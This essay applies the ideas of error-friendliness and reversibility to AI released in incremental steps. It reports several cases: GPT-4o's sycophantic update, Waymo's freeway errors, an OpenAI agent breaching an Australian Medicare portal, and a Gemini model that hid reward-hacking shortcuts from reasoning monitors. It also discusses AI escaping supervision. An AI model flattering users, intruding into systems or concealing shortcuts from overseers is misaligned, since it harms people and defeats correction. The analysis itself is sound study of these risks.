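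This is why he holds that reversibility promotes error-friendliness but not the other way round. In an error-friendly system, a faulty component causes only small-scale damage. If people can remove the component, they can stop the fault from affecting the rest of the system, so reversible parts make the whole system more error-friendly. But a system can tolerate its users' mistakes and still be indispensable. Computers tolerate many operating errors, but people often cannot remove them without endangering the work done with them.

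Kornwachs also recommends disconnecting systems from one another where practical. He criticises the hasty introduction of internet telephony in Germany, after which people lost their telephone service when their internet connection failed. Running two separate networks costs more, but people can still use one when the other fails.

Kornwachs equates the ideal of error-friendliness with error tolerance and leaves out error-proneness. He would like error-friendly technology to work regardless of its users' language, beliefs and qualifications, though he admits that designers can only approach this ideal. If everyone adopted one such design, it might tolerate a wide range of users, but no local variants would remain.

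The Weizsäckers' broader definition gives a further reason to value reversibility. People who can easily withdraw a technology can risk trying more alternatives, so reversibility can encourage useful deviations as well as limit the damage from harmful ones.

### Stopping a technology and undoing its harm

Withdrawing a technology does not repair the damage it has already done. Kornwachs acknowledges this and notes that clearing the world's landmines would take about 500 years at the current pace. Holling describes a similar problem on cattle ranges in the western United States, where grazing helped trees and shrubs displace grass. Once the trees had taken most of the water, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back.

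In *Reversible Experiments* (2016), the philosopher of technology Jan Bergen sets two conditions for reversibility. People must be able to stop developing and using a technology, and to undo its unwanted consequences. He applies these conditions to the disposal of highly radioactive waste deep underground and finds that it falls short of both.

In 1957 American experts proposed geological disposal as the most promising method for dealing with radioactive waste. Research, regulations and institutional commitments built up around it, while alternatives received much less attention. In 1987 the United States limited its search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain in 2011, but the country remained committed to geological disposal even though it had never opened a working site for civilian waste.

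As for undoing harm, Bergen ranks four strategies by how close they come to restoring the previous state:

- Remediation removes the source of the problem and relies partly on natural processes to reverse its effects.
- Reconstruction also removes the source, but people actively rebuild the previous state.
- Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it.
- Compensation goes to the victims when even containment is impossible.

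Geological disposal of nuclear waste is mainly containment. Current plans may allow people to retrieve the waste for up to a century, but retrieval becomes harder as workers fill and seal the repository. Bergen points out that partitioning and transmutation might one day shorten the time the waste stays dangerous to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. The waste may be out of reach by the time this process is available on a large scale.

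If the waste were kept accessible, somebody would have to guard it, perhaps for centuries, whereas a sealed repository is meant to stay safe without such care. A more reversible solution can therefore be less safe, which is a good reason not to substitute reversibility for the other criteria.

### Keeping decisions correctable

The British scholar David Collingridge wanted people to consider such problems before committing themselves. In 1980 he described a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive. Christine von Weizsäcker described a similar problem with her idea of a critical speed of innovation.

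Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He favoured correctable decisions, where people can discover a mistake quickly and remedy it cheaply, and the mistake makes little difference to the final result. When the cost of a remedy is unknown, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because people lose less when they abandon them.

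Keeping decisions reversible often means choosing many small units over a few large ones, even if the large ones are cheaper to run. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He used them to examine nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Collingridge also explained how planners can miss their own mistakes. If they expand the electricity supply to meet a forecast of demand that is too high, consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more electricity, so the forecast appears to have been correct. He called this the hedging circle.

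Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people learn by finding and removing errors, so he shares the Weizsäckers' interest in learning. But his errors were mistaken decisions that people should correct, while the Weizsäckers also include deviations that may prove useful and that people should sometimes protect.

Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge did not explain how to identify everyone a decision affects, or how to give them real influence over it. This is a serious gap because people may disagree about whether something is a mistake. For example, owners who profit from a power station have little reason to call it a mistake, even if their neighbours do.

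Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that people who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. That need not happen if people use the criteria to compare options. They can choose the more correctable of two power stations without requiring it to be perfectly correctable. The warning applies better to Collingridge's stricter view that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally, because some worthwhile projects, such as railway tunnels, are useless until they are finished.

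## What it asks of AI released in reversible steps

### Who has applied it to AI

Only one published work, Kornwachs's 2021 article on reversibility, appears to discuss both AI and error-friendliness under that name, and it covers AI in a few lines. He wants people to be able to switch off any automatic system and take over from it, if only briefly, and calls for more research on how far this demand can extend to robots and "intelligent objects". He also thinks a debate on reversibility should cover business models designed to make AI systems indispensable.

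He never calls an AI system error-friendly or error-hostile, but he gives neural networks, the basis of most current AI, as an example of a technology whose internal connections people can change or cut without impairing its main function. This property is useful, but it doesn't help anyone find the connections responsible for a particular error.

*Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the position of the Federation of German Scientists without using the term "error-friendliness", although Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker is a member of the federation. The paper responds to 23 voluntary principles that AI researchers and entrepreneurs adopted in California in 2017. It argues, much as the Weizsäckers do, that societies should act before a dangerous development gains irreversible momentum. But it also calls for developers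 to program ethical principles irrevocably into every AI. An error-friendly design should avoid this, because nobody could correct the principles if the developers got them wrong.

In her interview with Scharf, the historian Martina Heßler calls for "error literacy". She argues that AI produces new kinds of error, inherent in its statistical way of working, and that people need to understand where these errors come from. In her view, designers should make a machine's fallibility visible, and a small note telling users to double-check everything is not enough. She also suggests sometimes choosing a simpler technology, or none, instead of adding more technology to control the first.

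Guidance for software designers is similar. *Planning for Mistakes*, a Carnegie Mellon University textbook chapter, treats models as unreliable components and advises designers to build systems that remain useful when a model is wrong. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) recommends that users be able to interrupt automated processes and that the whole system be able to reverse unwanted effects. According to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), what counts as an error depends on expectations, so a recommendation system that is useful 60% of the time may be a success or a failure. These recommendations mostly concern error tolerance rather than error-proneness.

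### The case for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes the best-known case for incremental deployment, which means releasing a technology in limited steps and using the results of each step to decide on the next. It argues that a gradual transition to AI systems smarter than humans is better than a sudden one because people and institutions get time to adapt and make rules, and the company learns from how people use each system. OpenAI added that it would change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

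OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts this with the company's caution over GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI was then preparing for one decisive moment when highly capable AI would arrive. It now sees progress as continuous, and so expects experience with today's system to help make the next one safe.

GPT-2 also shows that a release in steps is not always reversible. OpenAI published four versions of increasing size over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. It could withhold the next version, but because it had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it could not take back any version that people had already downloaded.

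In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that some effects of a technology appear only once society uses it, so introducing it is a social experiment. He proposes 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. Several, such as monitoring, scaling up deliberately and being willing to stop, match OpenAI's reasoning. Others go well beyond it. The people affected should know about the experiment, have a say in it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. The experimenters should also avoid lock-in, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

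These further conditions matter because a company that sells a model has an interest in judging its own errors tolerable. They are also hard to meet. Someone who never uses a chatbot can still receive a fraudulent message written with one, and cannot leave the experiment.

How many errors people must accept before they learn from one depends on how often they recognise them. Suppose people recognise each occurrence of an error with probability d, independently of the others. The probability that they miss all of the first n occurrences is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of recognising at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which takes 5 occurrences if people recognise half of them, 29 if they recognise a tenth and 299 if they recognise one in a hundred.

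A smaller release spreads the occurrences over a longer time without reducing their number, so fewer follow while people are working out what to do. Better detection does reduce the number, so error-friendly deployment depends at least as much on noticing errors as on releasing in small steps.

### What people can take back

How much a withdrawal achieves depends on what people are trying to withdraw.

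| What is in use | How people can withdraw it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers | The provider restores an earlier version | The effects of past answers |
| Published weights | The publisher stops offering them | Copies on other people's computers |
| An agent's completed actions | People reverse them one by one, where possible | Disclosed data, messages already read |
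| An institution's dependence on a model | The institution rebuilds its staff, skills and procedures | Years of reduced ability |

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. Switching it off prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. Designers can make it more error-friendly by having it prepare drafts, work on copies and wait before deleting anything.

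Published weights resemble genetically modified organisms, which, as Kornwachs notes, people generally cannot recapture after release. But publishing weights also has an advantage under the Weizsäckers' concept, because people who hold their own copies can study a model's faults, adapt it and keep using it if the original provider makes a bad change. Publication therefore helps variants survive, but it also makes a dangerous variant almost impossible to remove. The first effect may well matter more for a modest model, but the second clearly matters more for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

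*AI Mismatches* (2025) offers a way to compare systems before anyone builds them, by rating how easily people can detect a system's errors and how much effort it takes to mitigate them. Retraining a model that detects financial fraud, for example, takes a lot of effort. *AI Mismatches* calls for a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk where errors are both severe and hard to detect. Rating detectability is a helpful check on reversibility, because the ability to withdraw a system is of little use to people who have not noticed a problem.

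### Four cases

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days after the release.

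OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It then promised to add such tests and to block releases over problems of this kind. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation rather thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

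OpenAI thus contained the error quickly and learned from it, but withdrawing the update did not solve the general problem of sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that it had no easy fix, and that dealing with it fully would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. Scale also made the error worse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It planned to let users adjust the model's behaviour more, but personal settings do not isolate users from a fault in the model they all share.

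In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI could still withdraw the model, but users lost more than they had in April, when very little was taken from them by the return to a slightly earlier version, because they had grown attached to GPT-4o.

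Waymo's driverless cars are an example of partial withdrawal. In November 2026 several drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The cars kept running on city streets, where they give over half a million rides a week.

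This is close to what error-friendliness requires. The errors were visible, the authorities could confine the cars to streets where they had not shown this fault, and passengers had other ways to travel. But it was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year, which casts some doubt on how much the company learned from the first. A pause would also be much more disruptive if cities came to rely on these cars. Humm and Lingner, in *KI‑Systeme*, point out that autonomous cars could be safer than human drivers on average and still expose traffic to large-scale cyberattacks.

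The third case went worse. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

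OpenAI could stop the agent but not undo the intrusion. For about three months, the government could not investigate, warn patients or look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. People can learn from an error only if they know about it, so prompt reporting to those affected should be a condition of deploying agents. Van de Poel's demand that experimental subjects be informed leads to the same conclusion.

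Google's case shows how developers can lose sight of errors by trying to prevent them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for misconduct such as shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without properly doing the task. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized this reasoning for shortcuts. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts but did not take fewer, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

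Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. Google must have had another way to identify shortcuts, because it counted the ones the reasoning did not mention. It cites the accident as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. That policy is error-friendly in the full sense, since it leaves a bad tendency visible so that people can study it. The drawback is that developers have to put up with reasoning they would rather not see.

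### When the first error may be the last

In all four cases, someone could still respond, but Bartosch and colleagues doubt that this will always be so. They expect that a strong AI, meaning one with a general ability to learn, would eventually improve itself faster than people could follow, making correction impossible. In *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar*, Hügel reports scientists' warnings that AI development could pass tipping points without anyone noticing at first. If a single error can end people's ability to correct the system, even perfect detection would come too late for them to fix it.

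Supporters of incremental deployment can reply that the decisive error is unlikely to be the first of its kind. Weaker models already flatter users, break into systems and conceal shortcuts. Developers can study these faults while they are still survivable, and can test a system in isolation before releasing it. Bartosch and colleagues themselves recommend pilot projects in a clearly defined space, with independent audits, to limit irreversible consequences.

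This reply is right about much of the learning, but it depends on a strong system's faults resembling those of weaker ones in the ways that matter. A weak model that tries to escape supervision will probably fail, and people will see it fail. A much stronger one might succeed, and people would then have learned from the earlier failures mainly about attempts they could detect.

Bartosch and colleagues regard the transition from weak to strong AI as continuous. Without a clear boundary, nobody can tell in advance which step will be the last reversible one, so a good record at one step is not enough to justify the next. Developers should also have to show that people could survive the new system's worst plausible error, even if the system conceals it.

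### Reversible steps and lasting dependence

Dependence can develop without any dramatic error. Suppose ten hospitals in a region hand X-ray reading over to AI, one at a time. The first can easily reverse its decision, because the other nine still have experienced radiologists who could help. The tenth hospital's decision looks just as small, but afterwards no hospital in the region has radiologists who could help. Each hospital checked that it could go back and was right at the time, but the region as a whole no longer can.

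Humm and Lingner describe how this might happen in medicine. After AI has produced good diagnoses for a long time, doctors may gradually come to trust it blindly, especially a new generation who have never worked without it. Their own expertise then declines, and so does their ability to notice when the AI is wrong. As in the Weizsäckers' warning about crops, the danger comes from the technology's success. Kornwachs suspects more generally that technologies are hard to withdraw once they have thoroughly penetrated an existing one, as computing has in manufacturing, though he offers this as a question for research.

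Institutions can test and reduce their dependence on AI. Hospitals, for example, could have doctors read some scans without AI and compare the results, or switch the system off for a day to see whether they could cope. They could also keep a second system from a different developer, although two systems trained on similar data may share faults. Someone also has to add up the dependence across all hospitals, since no single hospital can see the total.

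Such reserves cost money and seem wasteful while everything works. Humm and Lingner argue that greater efficiency risks lower stability, citing supply chains that collapsed in the Covid pandemic because firms had kept so little in stock. A hospital that stops training its doctors in unaided diagnosis will be cheaper to run, and a supplier that wants the hospital to depend on it will not object. The objection about dependence is easier to answer than the one about a first fatal error, but voluntary precautions probably won't be enough, so regulators would have to require the reserves, at least in essential services.

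### Improving a technology or refusing it

So far, error-friendliness has mainly served as a guide to design, one that calls for keeping steps small, making errors visible and maintaining alternatives. Aliman (2020) makes a similar argument without the Weizsäckers' term, recommending that AI safety rely on corrective methods instead of prohibitive ones. The Weizsäckers also used the concept as a reason to reject nuclear power, and a slightly better reactor would not have answered their objection.

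A designer who uses error-friendliness to compare versions only has to show that one handles errors better than another. Someone who uses it to refuse a technology has to show that a plausible error would be intolerable, and that no practical change in the technology's design or scale would make it tolerable. An AI that could permanently escape human control would meet this test, but the flattering GPT-4o update does not, because OpenAI could withdraw and correct it.

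Bartosch and colleagues use both approaches when they discuss AI in court. They want only people to staff the higher courts that review decisions made with AI, which would keep a faulty system from confirming its own errors. They then say they lean towards banning AI from judicial proceedings altogether. By the standard of error-friendliness, the choice between the two depends largely on how well and how quickly appeals correct mistakes, since a court can refund a fine but not time already spent in prison.

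They would also reverse the burden of proof. The 2017 conference included a principle only if 90% of participants agreed with it. They argue that under the precautionary principle, the development or use of a technology should need 90% approval instead. That seems reasonable for AI that might escape control, but much too strict to apply to all AI, because refusing a technology can also be a mistake. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is correct, a general ban would allow injuries that the cars could have prevented.

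A temporary ban is easier to reverse than most releases, because a government can lift it when the evidence improves. It works less well if other countries carry on, and Bartosch and colleagues concede that some may take advantage of another's restraint. They also note that societies have occasionally given up dangerous technologies, such as biological and chemical weapons and CFCs, but usually only after they had caused harm.
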